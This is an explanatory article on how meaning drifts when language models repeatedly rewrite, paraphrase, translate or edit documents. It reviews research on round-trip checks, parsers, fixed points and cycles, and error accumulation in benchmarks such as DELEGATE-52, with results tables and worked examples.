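Google Translate scored slightly higher on shared wording but far lower on xCOMET. Its output supports the lower score: in one passage, "a crucial system regulating global climate" came back as "a crucial global air-conditioning system". Kopanov and Atanasova call this a surface fidelity trap. Cosine similarity ranked the four translators correctly but hardly separated them, with averages from 0.854 to 0.979, because a passage about exploring a temple stays close to others on that subject even after its facts have gone wrong.

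xCOMET has its own faults, which showed up when they read 54 pairs of original and output. It punished harmless changes. One news passage came back from GPT-4o mini almost word for word and scored 0.012. Claude Haiku 4.5's version of the same passage turned "underestimate" into "overestimate" and also scored 0.012. The metric had reacted mainly to formatting symbols and proper names. In legal text it erred the other way. A clause scored 0.817 although "affiliates" had become "subsidiaries", which could narrow its protection, since a subsidiary is only one type of affiliate. Of 13 legal outputs that scored above 0.72, ten contained a substitution with legal consequences. One of them had lost the phrase "including but not limited to" and scored 0.895.

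xCOMET scores averaged over many passages still ranked the translators in the same order as the manual reading did. The metric is therefore usable for choosing a reviser, but it is unsafe for approving a single contract. The researchers did the manual reading themselves, without independent annotators.

The study also gives a reason to keep comparing each version with the source text. GPT-4o mini's average was 0.639 after the first round trip and 0.640 after the tenth, so the measured loss occurred in the first trip. Comparing the ninth version with the tenth would not have revealed it. Google Translate reached a fixed point after about five trips, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano kept losing a little each time.

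### Round-trip checks

Round trips can also serve as a measure of meaning change. A model told to convert the recipe to ounces, and then to convert the result back to grams, should return the butter as 200 g. If it returns 800 g, one of the two steps went wrong, though the result doesn't show which. A model that rounds to 7 ounces will return 198 g, which a strict comparison counts as an error. A model that ignores both instructions gets a perfect score because it returns the recipe unchanged.

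*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) examined that last possibility for DELEGATE-52, a benchmark in which models edit documents from 52 professional fields through chains of round trips. A model judge assessed 12,409 single steps and rated the instruction as fully or partly carried out in 94% of them, including 17% where it was only partly carried out. Those partial edits were probably easier to undo, which would have raised the score. Many real revisions can't be tested with a round trip because instructions such as "make this clearer" have no inverse. A round trip therefore shows how well a reviser preserves content in general, but can't confirm that a particular rewrite preserved it.

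Amrollahi and colleagues applied the idea to law. They took 227 rules from the Texas codes on traffic and wildlife and had models translate each rule $x$ into formal logic, back into English, and into logic again:

$$x \;\to\; y \;\to\; x' \;\to\; y'$$

A solver, a program that can prove two formulas equivalent, then compared $y$ with $y'$. At the first attempt, 45% to 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the legal code. When a rule failed, a model looked for the first step that had lost the meaning and redid the work from there, up to three times. This revision loop, with the solver as critic, raised the share that passed to between 79% and 86% when each model diagnosed its own errors. The rules that no method could repair included some with exceptions and some whose numerical limits depended on a condition.

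A formula can pass the solver's check without fully capturing the rule. One of the researchers, who didn't know the solver's verdicts, compared 25 rules with their formulas. Of the 14 formulas that had passed, 1 was not fully faithful, compared with 3 of the 11 that had failed. All four faults were minor, such as a wrong bound or a missing qualifier. The difference is in the expected direction but is weak evidence, because if four flawed formulas were distributed at random among the 25, three or more would land in the failing group about one time in five. Most of the failing formulas were faithful, so the check also raises many false alarms. The NLI comparison of $x$ with $x'$ covered far more cases and found a difference in the same direction. Pooled over all the repair methods, it labelled the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 29% of failing rules and 16% of passing ones. It labelled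 them equivalent for 38% of failing rules and 42% of passing ones, so that label barely distinguishes the groups.

Translating a formal statement back into ordinary language can also hide the error it should reveal. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to methods that compare the back-translation with the original text. In the proof language Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula that uses this operation by mistake would naturally be translated back as "3 minus 5", and the English would match although the formula is wrong. Comparing $y$ with $y'$ avoids relying on the English alone, but Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss errors. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second formula will lack it too. The two formulas then agree, and the solver can't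 detect the loss because it never receives the original rule.

### Parsers for one kind of document

Laban and colleagues needed to score thousands of round trips and didn't trust any general measure, so they wrote a parser for each of their 52 fields. A parser converts a document into labelled parts, and a second function compares the parts of two versions. For a recipe, the parts are the ingredients (each with a name, quantity and unit), the steps and the tips. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score substantially, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients doesn't affect it. An added or missing "not" in a step is harder to score because steps are free text and have to be compared with some measure of sentence similarity, which has the usual weaknesses.

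They then checked whether simpler, general measures would have been enough. For 9,851 edited documents, they compared each measure's scores with the parser's by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT 5.4 as a judge did best, at 0.634, but ROUGE-L, which is free, was close behind at 0.624. Many of those documents were easy cases, though, because the model had cut so much that length alone revealed the damage. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original, the judge's correlation fell to 0.474, and edit distance, ROUGE-L and a locally run embedding model all scored near 0.40. Squaring 0.474 gives 0.22, the basis for the paper's statement that general measures capture at most 25% of the variance. The same calculation on the full set gives 40%.

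Edit distance and ROUGE-L scored good documents too low because their wording had changed, while embeddings and model judges scored documents with serious errors too high. The model judge also cost between four and five dollars per thousand comparisons, enough to roughly double the experiment's budget.

This comparison treats the parsers' results as the truth, so anything a parser overlooks counts against the other measures. The researchers did test the parsers by requiring that deleting a given share of a document's blocks lower the score by at least that share. They also read low-scoring outputs to find cases where formatting had caused parsing errors. The judge had to sum up a whole document in one number from 0 to 100, and might have done better with a checklist.

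### Choosing a measure

| Kind of text | Measure to use | What a person should still read |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, ledgers, calendars, configuration files | a parser | notes and other free text |
| Rules that fit into formal logic | round trip with a solver | conditions and exceptions, against the original |
| Light copy-edits | edit distance, with a list of the changes | every changed word |
| Reports and articles | claim inventory, with questions or a checklist for a model judge | hedges, emphasis, the conclusion |
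| Contracts | a list of terms that must survive verbatim | the whole text, by a lawyer |

The table omits embeddings because they are least reliable on the small changes that matter most. They can show that a text has gone off topic, but revision seldom causes that.

A parser is the best choice wherever someone can write one, because it compares the things that readers use and ignores the rest. Its results are repeatable, it takes almost no compute, and a failed comparison shows which field changed. It is also easy to test by changing a quantity and checking whether the score drops. Other measures should also be tested before anyone relies on them, using pairs of texts that share their wording but differ in meaning, and pairs that share their meaning but differ in wording. Frias found neither kind of pair in the test suites of four widely used software components.

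A few lines of code can extract numbers, dates, names, negations and words such as "unless", "only" and "may" from prose. On the night-bus paragraph, this check would have flagged the loss of the 38% figure and the 140 survey replies, and the removal of "not" and "unless" from the recommendation. An editor would have to compare the change to the recommendation with the record of requested changes, because the critic had asked for a positive wording. The check would have missed the two invented additions, about night-shift workers and about buses in other towns, because they contain none of these markers.

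## What repeated rewriting does to short texts

When a model revises text for a critic, some changes come from the critic's comments and others from the model's own habits, and it is hard to tell them apart. Experiments without a critic isolate the habits by giving the model the same general instruction every round, such as "paraphrase this text" or "improve it", and having it revise its own previous version. Most of the texts are a sentence or a paragraph long, so a reader can trace each change. Many stop changing within a few rounds, but this is weak evidence that they have kept their meaning.

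### Fixed points and cycles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, treat repeated paraphrasing as a dynamical system, which is a set of states plus a rule for moving from one state to the next. Here the states are texts and the rule is the model:

$$T_{n+1} = P(T_n)$$

Applying a paraphrase step $P$ repeatedly to a source text $T_0$ produces a chain of texts. If $P$ always gives the same output for the same input and the texts can't grow without limit, the chain must eventually repeat. There are only finitely many texts below a given length, so some version must recur, and the sequence repeats from there. The chain may reach a *fixed point*, a text that $P$ leaves unchanged, or it may alternate forever between two texts, with $P(A) = B$ and $P(B) = A$, which is a *2-cycle*. A fixed point or cycle that draws in chains from other starting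 texts is an *attractor*.

This argument guarantees that a text will eventually repeat, but not that it will repeat soon, because the number of possible paragraphs is enormous. It also doesn't predict which texts the chain ends up on.

Real models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always takes the most likely next word (*greedy decoding*), and higher values give unlikely words a better chance. With randomness, the process is a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for the next text depend only on the current one. With or without randomness, the source text affects later versions only through the first rewrite. If a date disappears in round 1, it can return only if the model happens to generate it again.

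### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang and colleagues ran the experiment on 1,000 English sentences, from sources as different as Yelp reviews and scientific writing, and on 400 Chinese sentences. Each chain lasted 15 rounds. In each round, the model wrote ten candidate paraphrases, and the most probable one became the next input.

The chains mostly fell into 2-cycles. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compare each version with the one two rounds earlier, using the normalised edit distance $d$:

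$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d(T_3, T_1) + d(T_4, T_2) + \dots + d(T_M, T_{M-2})}{M-2}$$

$M$ is the number of rounds. A perfect 2-cycle gives $\tau = 1$. Six of the eight models tested on English scored as follows:

| Model | $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |

For GPT-4o-mini, versions two rounds apart differed by 17% on average. The Chinese chains alternated too, and Qwen2.5-72B had a particularly strong cycle in both languages.

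A high $\tau$ can mean that a text alternates between two versions, but a text that never changes would also score 1, because each version matches the one two rounds earlier. The full grid of pairwise differences rules out the second explanation here, since odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did even-numbered ones, but the two groups differed. A more important limitation for meaning is that $\tau$ leaves out the source text. Its sum begins by comparing $T_3$ with $T_1$, so it can't detect anything lost in the first rewrite.

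The texts alternate because a model instructed to paraphrase is not supposed to return the same text, which discourages fixed points, and because paraphrase works in both directions. If $B$ is a good rewording of $A$, then $A$ is a good rewording of $B$, and often the most likely one. Other reversible tasks had the same pattern. On paragraphs, $\tau$ was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.83 for simplifying, 0.86 for polishing, 0.87 for translating back and forth, and 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of programs that models rewrite repeatedly, describes earlier work in which code also alternated between a few variants, depending on the prompt.

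Wang and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which is how surprising a text is to a model. They measured it forwards, for each version given the one before it, and backwards, for each version given the one after it. The backward figure started high, meaning that the early texts were hard to recover from their paraphrases, and then dropped until it matched the forward figure. The changes that were hard to undo therefore came early, but perplexity concerns wording, so this doesn't prove that they were losses of meaning.

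### What two settled texts had lost

One of the chains starts from a sentence about the filibuster, the practice in the US Senate of holding up a vote by prolonging debate. GPT-4o-mini did the paraphrasing. These are the parts that changed most:

| Version | The filibuster is | It restrains | It stops them from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T_0$ | "a balance" | "51 senators" | "steamrolling the opposition" |
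| $T_7$ | "a safeguard" | "a majority of 51 senators" | "dominating the minority" |
| $T_8$ | "a protection" | "a simple majority of 51 senators" | "overpowering the minority" |
| $T_9$ | "a safeguard" | "a simple majority of 51 senators" | "dominating the minority" |

The later versions explain that 51 is a majority, which the source sentence did not say. The addition is true and probably helps readers who don't know that the Senate has 100 members. The word "simple" first appears in round 8, when the chain was already alternating, and remains in round 9, so the cycle was still adding content.

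The losses are subtler. A "balance" weighs two sides against each other, while a "safeguard" or "protection" implies a danger, so the change makes the sentence friendlier to the filibuster. Changing "steamrolling" to "dominating" removes the writer's scorn and describes a lasting relationship between two groups instead of forcing something through over objections. I would hesitate to call any one of these changes a distortion in a claim inventory, and an editor might accept them all.

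Still, neither of the two alternating forms contains the original's "balance" or its "steamrolling", so the chain settled somewhere other than where it began.

A paragraph praising Australia lost more of its meaning. The source text ends by calling Australia "the best country in the world". This weakened to "one of the finest places in the world" by round 3 and "one of the most remarkable places" by round 5, and round 7 kept that phrase almost exactly. The writer also says that goods originally made all over the world "are made right here on our shores". In the first rewrite, products from around the globe "are available right here", which turns local manufacturing into imports. Every later version that mentions the shops repeats this change.

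### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried to break the chains' cycles to get more varied paraphrases. Neither choosing one of four prompts at random in each round nor alternating between GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B worked. The other models' versions also became more predictable to Llama3-8B as the rounds went on, which suggests that the models tend towards the same style. Revising with a second model is therefore unlikely to cancel out the first model's stylistic bias.

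Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as high as 1.5 made versions differ more but left the alternation in place, and going higher produced nonsense. Other interventions weakened the cycle to varying degrees:

| Intervention | $\tau$ without it | $\tau$ with it |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt demanding varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms (5% of the text per round) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
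| Inserting or deleting words (5%) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words (5%) | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Even 0.67 indicates a strong cycle, because versions two rounds apart differed by 33%, while a direct paraphrase differs from its input by 68%. When the model also saw its previous version and was asked for something different from both, it cycled through three texts instead of two.

Passing on the least probable candidate reduced the repetition, but these chains also strayed further from the source text's meaning. Variety and preserving meaning are separate goals, so a chain can repeat itself and still lose the meaning. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a candidate at random as a compromise.

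### Edits that shrink towards a floor

With a more cautious instruction, the text settles on one version instead of alternating. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. They did this at both the default temperature and temperature 0, and added 15 abstracts from 2020 for comparison.

| Abstracts | Returned unchanged at least once | Average rounds until then | Unchanged in the last round |
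|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, default temperature | 94% | 4.66 | 56% |
| 2025, temperature 0 | 100% | 2.60 | 92% |
| 2020, temperature 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 80% |

The last column shows that an abstract returned unchanged has not necessarily reached a fixed point. At the default temperature, 47 abstracts came back unchanged in at least one round, but only 28 did so in round 10, so the other 19 had started changing again. Four abstracts started changing again even at temperature 0, where a perfectly deterministic model would have kept returning them unchanged.

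These chains stopped changing partly because of the prompt, which instructs the model to leave a sentence alone if it is already optimal, to revise only for a genuine improvement, and to avoid swapping synonyms. A paraphrasing prompt instructs it to do nearly the opposite. GPT-5.5 is also much newer than the models in the paraphrasing study, and the two experiments can't separate the effect of the model from that of the instruction.

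Wu and colleagues call the process *textual relaxation*, by analogy with a physical system that returns to equilibrium. They fit a curve to the average size of each edit at the default temperature:

$$\Delta_t \approx A e^{-kt} + c$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the normalised edit distance between $V_t$ and $V_{t+1}$. The fitted values are $A = 0.0585$, $k = 0.923$ and $c = 0.0070$, and the curve accounts for 99% of the variation in the averages. The first four steps come out as follows:

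| Rewrite | $t$ | $0.0585\,e^{-0.923t}$ | Step size, after adding 0.0070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0585 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0232 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0092 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0037 | 0.011 |

Each round, the part of the edit above the floor $c$ shrinks by about 60%. The floor is 0.7% of the text, or around ten characters in a 1,500-character abstract, which is enough to delete a "not" or insert a "may".

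The curve also doesn't show the direction of the edits. A hundred rounds at the floor could alter as much as 70% of the text if the small edits all push the same way, or produce no net change if they undo one another. Edit sizes would be the same in both cases, so they can help someone decide when to stop but can't measure drift.

### Chains that keep moving

Some chains of rewrites don't settle. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) took the opening sentences of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news stories and had four models rephrase them 50 times. In the main prompt, they told the models to preserve all the original meaning. With greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. With sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the chains contained many more distinct sentences.

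Running GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds didn't exhaust the supply:

| Source of the sentences | Distinct versions in 50 rounds (mean) | Distinct versions in 500 rounds (mean) | Chains still producing new versions in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film scripts | 24.1 | 104.2 | 67.3% |
| Book summaries | 24.2 | 105.6 | 66.0% |
| News | 30.7 | 162.8 | 76.0% |

The paraphrasing study, where randomness barely disturbed the cycles, used a different procedure, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Wang and colleagues passed the most probable of ten candidates to the next round, which removes much of the randomness, and they counted near-matches as similar. Geng and colleagues passed on a single random draw and counted a version as new if even a comma differed. Their 500-round chains still moved away from and often returned to a core of about ten sentences.

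Longer sentences tended to produce more versions, though the strength of this relationship varied a lot. For GPT-4o-mini with sampling, the correlation between length and number of versions was 0.64 on book summaries and 0.23 on film scripts. In another test, on whole paragraphs, exact repeats were rare, but short sentences within the paragraphs could persist through repeated rewriting. For example, "I don't think so." appeared 50 times in 50 rounds of one chain.

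Rewrites of the five-word sentence "We begin with a prologue." show how the decoding method and the model affect meaning. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start" under both decoding methods, which is harmless. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". That cycle is just as stable, but both versions replace the speaker with a story.

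With sampling, Llama's sentence got longer. In round 2, the prologue "sets the scene". By round 10, it also lays the groundwork for later events, and by round 50, the sentence has 36 words and includes the claim that those events will unfold "in a logical and coherent way". The source text contains no claim about later events. Most of the additions were small and plausible, and measuring claim retention would not detect any of them because the prologue is still in the sentence.

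### Vague and specific instructions over twelve versions

Few people repeatedly ask a model for paraphrases, and "make it better" is a more familiar request. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) compares that request with more specific instructions. The study used 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics, and tested four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote a first answer and then rewrote it eleven times. For each rewrite, the model received only its previous output and the instruction, not the original task.

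Small differences in the wording of the instruction affected how much the text kept changing. After Claude had written twelve versions of an idea under the instruction "make it better", the last two still differed by 0.169 on average, measured as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Under "refine it", they differed by 0.068. When the instruction asked for more novel and surprising ideas, they differed by 0.207, and the final ideas were far from the first ones (0.734 on the same scale).

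One of those chains began with a proposal to map ocean currents with swarms of small sensors. In the second version the sensors became engineered microbes, in the third they formed a quantum-entangled ocean mind, and by the twelfth the ocean was the universe's unfinished autobiography. The instruction asked for surprise, so much of the change was requested. But the original brief asked for a feasible scientific idea, and nobody withdrew that requirement, though the model no longer had it. A Gemini model's rating for feasibility fell from 5 to 1 by the third version, while its rating for originality rose from 6 to 9. Both ratings then stayed the same for nine more rewrites while the content kept changing, so a flat score doesn't show that a text has stopped changing.

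Rewriting failed differently on code. The strongest models did best on their first attempt, with Claude passing the tests on 90% of tasks in one condition, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth version, even as the embeddings changed less and less between versions. Under vague prompts, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. Javaji and colleagues read this as a model locking onto one solution and then over-engineering it. Withholding the task probably contributed too, because a model that can't see what the tests require may rename or repackage something they rely on. The collapse is therefore better evidence about loops that withhold the task than about rewriting code in general.

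The mathematics texts moved least of all, but their accuracy improved. Across the twelve versions, Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% and Claude's from 32.4% to 45.2%. An instruction to elaborate on each step worked best, with final accuracies of 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama, while asking for an alternative method often left accuracy below 20%. The exact figures deserve some caution because a Gemini model graded the answers against the known solutions, and 82% is surprisingly high for such a small model on problems chosen for their difficulty. Small changes to the text can still affect correctness. One solution gave a threshold of $n \geq 15$ in its second version and the correct $n \geq 14$ in its third. A change like that would barely alter the text's embedding, whether it corrected an error or introduced one.

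### Why settling doesn't show that the meaning survived

Suppose a model revises both "The drug may reduce pain" and "The drug reduces pain" into "The drug relieves pain", then makes no further changes. Both chains of revisions have reached the same fixed point, with an edit size of zero. Only the first text's meaning has changed, because it lost the hedge "may". Measuring the later versions can't reveal this difference, since they are identical in both chains.

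Geng and colleagues include a standard theorem that makes the point general. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the probabilities of each possible text in two chains with different sources, and let $\mathbf{P}$ be one round of rewriting. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X\mathbf{P} \,\|\, Y\mathbf{P}) \leq D_{\mathrm{KL}}(X \,\|\, Y)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how easily someone could tell from the output which chain it came from. Another round of revision can make this harder or leave it unchanged, but can't make it easier. The theorem implies that a reviser without access to the source can't reliably restore a distinction that earlier rounds erased. Loss isn't inevitable, though, since a reviser that returns every text unchanged loses nothing.

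A strong attractor can erase a great deal. Perez, Kovac and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts from model to model and warn that biases too small to matter in one output can grow over many. According to *Mutation Without Variation*, they found that toxicity, positivity and difficulty moved towards equilibrium values, and they estimated each attractor by regressing a property's final value on its initial one. With a straight line, this looks like

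$$x_{\text{final}} = a + b\,x_{\text{initial}}$$

The attractor is the point where the starting and final values are equal, $a/(1-b)$. As a made-up example, suppose positivity runs from 0 to 10, with $a = 6$ and $b = 0.1$. A scathing review that starts at 2 ends at 6.2, and a glowing one that starts at 9 ends at 6.9. Convergence is stronger when $b$ is closer to zero, and a reader can then learn less about the reviewer's opinion from the final text.

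Some evidence does suggest that models with more stable rewrites also preserve the source better. In the paraphrasing study, models with stronger cycles stayed closer to the source text, and for most models the similarity dropped in the first round and then roughly held. But the study measured similarity by the cosine of sentence embeddings, which often misses the changes that matter, and the drop in the first round still means that the text moved away from the source.

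Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by giving Gemini 3.5 Flash the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts from the temperature-0 runs. It chose the tenth revision every time and gave all three versions 5 out of 5 for technical fidelity. The abstracts probably did keep most of their content, since the average first edit changed only 6% of the text. But the researchers used only one judge and didn't plant errors to check whether it would catch them. They also didn't give it abstracts from the default-temperature runs, where the texts changed more. Even with an infallible judge, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with damage to as many as a quarter of all abstracts, at the usual 95% confidence level. A claim inventory for each of the ten abstracts would have been a better test.

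## How errors accumulate over translation chains and long editing jobs

GPT-5.5 could revise an abstract ten times, apparently without changing its content. Models that translated a news story or reorganised a ledger did much worse over a similar number of steps. Two studies measured these losses with chains of round trips. Neither included a critic, so all the damage came from the reviser, and the results measure its error rate without a critic to catch mistakes or provoke new ones.

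### A hundred trips through another language

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, took passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news, 150 of each, and translated them out of English and back up to 100 times. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024. There were three set-ups:

- One model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, translated into a single language and back. The language was French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai.
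- Llama and Mistral shared the work on news stories, with a random choice between them for each translation, via French or Thai.
- Two or three models (the third was Gemma-2-9B) took the text through two or four languages before returning to English.

After each round trip, they compared the new English version with the source text. Five measures, including BLEU, tracked how far the wording and general sense had moved. For factuality they used FActScore, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and the source text as the reference:

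$$F_t = \frac{\text{facts in } V_t \text{ that } V_0 \text{ supports}}{\text{facts in } V_t}$$

The denominator counts only facts in the new version, so this score detects distortions and additions but largely misses omissions. A version that kept three true sentences and dropped the rest could still score well, so the score is not the same as claim retention.

The choice of language made a large difference. These are the average slopes of the factuality score on news stories, where a more negative number means a faster loss:

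| Language | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

The slopes are useful for ranking languages, but they can't be the average loss per trip over the whole chain, because at 0.038 per trip a perfect score would reach zero after 27 trips. The standard errors are also about half as large as the slopes, though Thai came last for both models on all three kinds of text. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely a language resembles English and how much of it the models saw in training. The alphabet can't fully explain them, because Vietnamese also uses Latin letters but did worse than French, German and Dutch.

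One sentence that Llama sent through Thai went like this:

| Round trips | Who | What happened | The 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a lorry driver, fined | slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car | the car's value, in pounds |
| 2 | a lorry driver, fined | one slab fell off and damaged a passing car | the car's maximum value, in pounds |
| 10 | a bus, fined | a rock came off the bus and cars swerved off the road | the fine, in dollars |
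| 50 | a bus, compensated | a rock hit the bus and there was an explosion | the compensation, in dollars |
| 100 | a small car, compensated | a rock hit the car and there was an explosion | the compensation, in dollars |

The number was still there after all hundred trips, so a check for missing figures would have found only the wrong currency. But it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, and the party at fault became the victim. An editor might let through the changes in the first two trips. By the tenth, the text no longer mentioned the driver and contained nothing that could be used to restore him. This is a single chain, chosen as an illustration, and most were probably less colourful.

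Sharing the work between two models didn't protect the text. When the chain went through Thai, the pair's slope was −0.035, slightly better than Mistral alone and much worse than Llama alone. When it went through French, the pair scored worse than either model alone on the measures of wording.

Chains through several languages lost nearly all factual accuracy early on. When Llama and Mistral translated through both French and Thai, the source text supported only 6.3% of the facts in the output after ten round trips. Adding Chinese and German lowered this to 5.4%, but the comparison is a little unfair because the longer route had involved 50 translations by then and the shorter one 30. Adding Gemma to the shorter route raised the figure to 7.5%, although the researchers had expected more models to do more harm. After 100 round trips, all three chains were at 4%.

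The same three models also lost facts when they repeatedly rephrased 30 news stories in English, and they were still losing them at the hundredth rewrite. With rephrasing, the chain that used all three models lost facts fastest, so the effect of adding a model seems to depend on the task.

### What temperature and stricter prompts changed

Two cheap changes helped. Mohamed and colleagues tested both with Llama on 30 news stories, the first of them via French.

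At a temperature close to zero, factuality fell slightly over the first two trips and then held steady. It fell faster at higher temperatures, and at 1.0 it never levelled off. In one story, the near-zero version still described UEFA, European football's governing body, fining the English and Irish associations after people booed their anthems. At 0.5, someone had "insulted" the anthems. At 0.75, the anthems were "deemed offensive", which wrongly makes the anthems themselves the offence. The version at 1.0 mentions only "incidents" before the match.

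They also compared three prompts. The simplest asked only for a translation, and the standard one also asked the model to preserve all the original meaning. The strictest told it not to add, omit or modify any detail and to keep the tone. More of the facts survived with each stricter prompt.

Neither change prevents all errors. The standard prompt included an instruction to preserve the meaning, yet the lorry driver still became a bus. A low temperature keeps the text stable after the first round trips, but it also preserves any errors they introduced. The loss rates were measured on models with seven to nine billion parameters, but in the later experiment with Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, GPT-4o mini lost some quality in its first round trip and practically none after that.

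### Twenty edits to a working document

DELEGATE-52, the benchmark Laban and colleagues published in April 2026, is closer to office work. It contains 310 *work environments* across 52 professional fields. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the tasks don't need.

Every task is a pair of instructions, one to make a change and one to reverse it. In one environment, the document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. In one task, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files in date order. In another, it converts the amounts to euros. Some edits would destroy information needed to reverse them, such as the original order of a document's sections, so the model must record that information in an extra file.

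Each edit takes place in a new session. The model gets the current files and an instruction, but not the source text or any record of its earlier edits. After each pair of edits, the parser for that field scores the document against the source text from 0 to 100. A full run has ten round trips, or 20 edits, and cycles through the available tasks. These are the scores for six of the 19 models:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
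|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three lost a quarter of the content on average, and the full set of 19 lost half.

A short test would have missed much of this. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after one round trip and 16 points apart after ten. Many tests of models are that short. The translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), for example, translates single sentences into another language and back once. That may be enough to compare translators, but it can't show how well a model performs over a long job.

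Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models kept it essentially intact through all 20 edits, whereas even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' standard for readiness (a score of at least 98) in only 11 of the 52 fields. Microsoft Research's follow-up post of 15 May 2026, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, reports an average loss below 1% on Python, compared with 19% to 34% for strong models across all fields. Laban and colleagues link this difference to training. Developers can automatically check a program's output and reward a model for getting it right, which is much harder to do for a recipe.

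Prose did worse than structured files. In a separate test of single round trips with GPT 5.2, files from science and engineering averaged 97.3, while everyday documents averaged 89.9. Documents with many function words, such as "the" and "of", lost more, while repetitive ones lost less. Both effects were modest, but they suggest that a model that does well on code may do worse on reports.

All of these scores are for models released by March 2026, and later models probably lose less. The final score rose from 14.7 for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4. In July 2026, *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on 210 editing tasks with documents in their native file formats. Performance still fell substantially when agents had to track more steps or preserve more of a document's structure. Its tasks and scoring differ from those of DELEGATE-52, so it can't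 show how much the loss rate has changed.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

Laban and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 on documents of different lengths in five fields. The score for 1,000-token documents fell from 97.3 after one round trip to 91.4 after ten, while the score for 10,000-token documents fell from 90.1 to 59.9. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. Long documents lose more in each round trip, and steady accumulation of those losses over ten round trips would produce at least this fivefold increase, although the paper describes it as a snowball effect.

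Irrelevant files did little harm at first but more later. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and 6.3 after ten. The other three models in this test gained between 2.8 and 8.4 points after ten round trips.

Tools ought to help, because a model that can run code can change one column of a ledger without copying out the rest. In the main experiment the models had to write out every file in full. Four of them repeated it with tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse:

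| Model | Without tools, after 20 edits | With tools, after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

One reason may be that the models often didn't use the tools for targeted changes. GPT 4.1 wrote the files out itself for 75% of its edits and ran code for only 10%. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45%, and its score fell much less. The tools also gave the models two to five times as much text to read. The benchmark deliberately leaves out jobs a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools would presumably have helped most.

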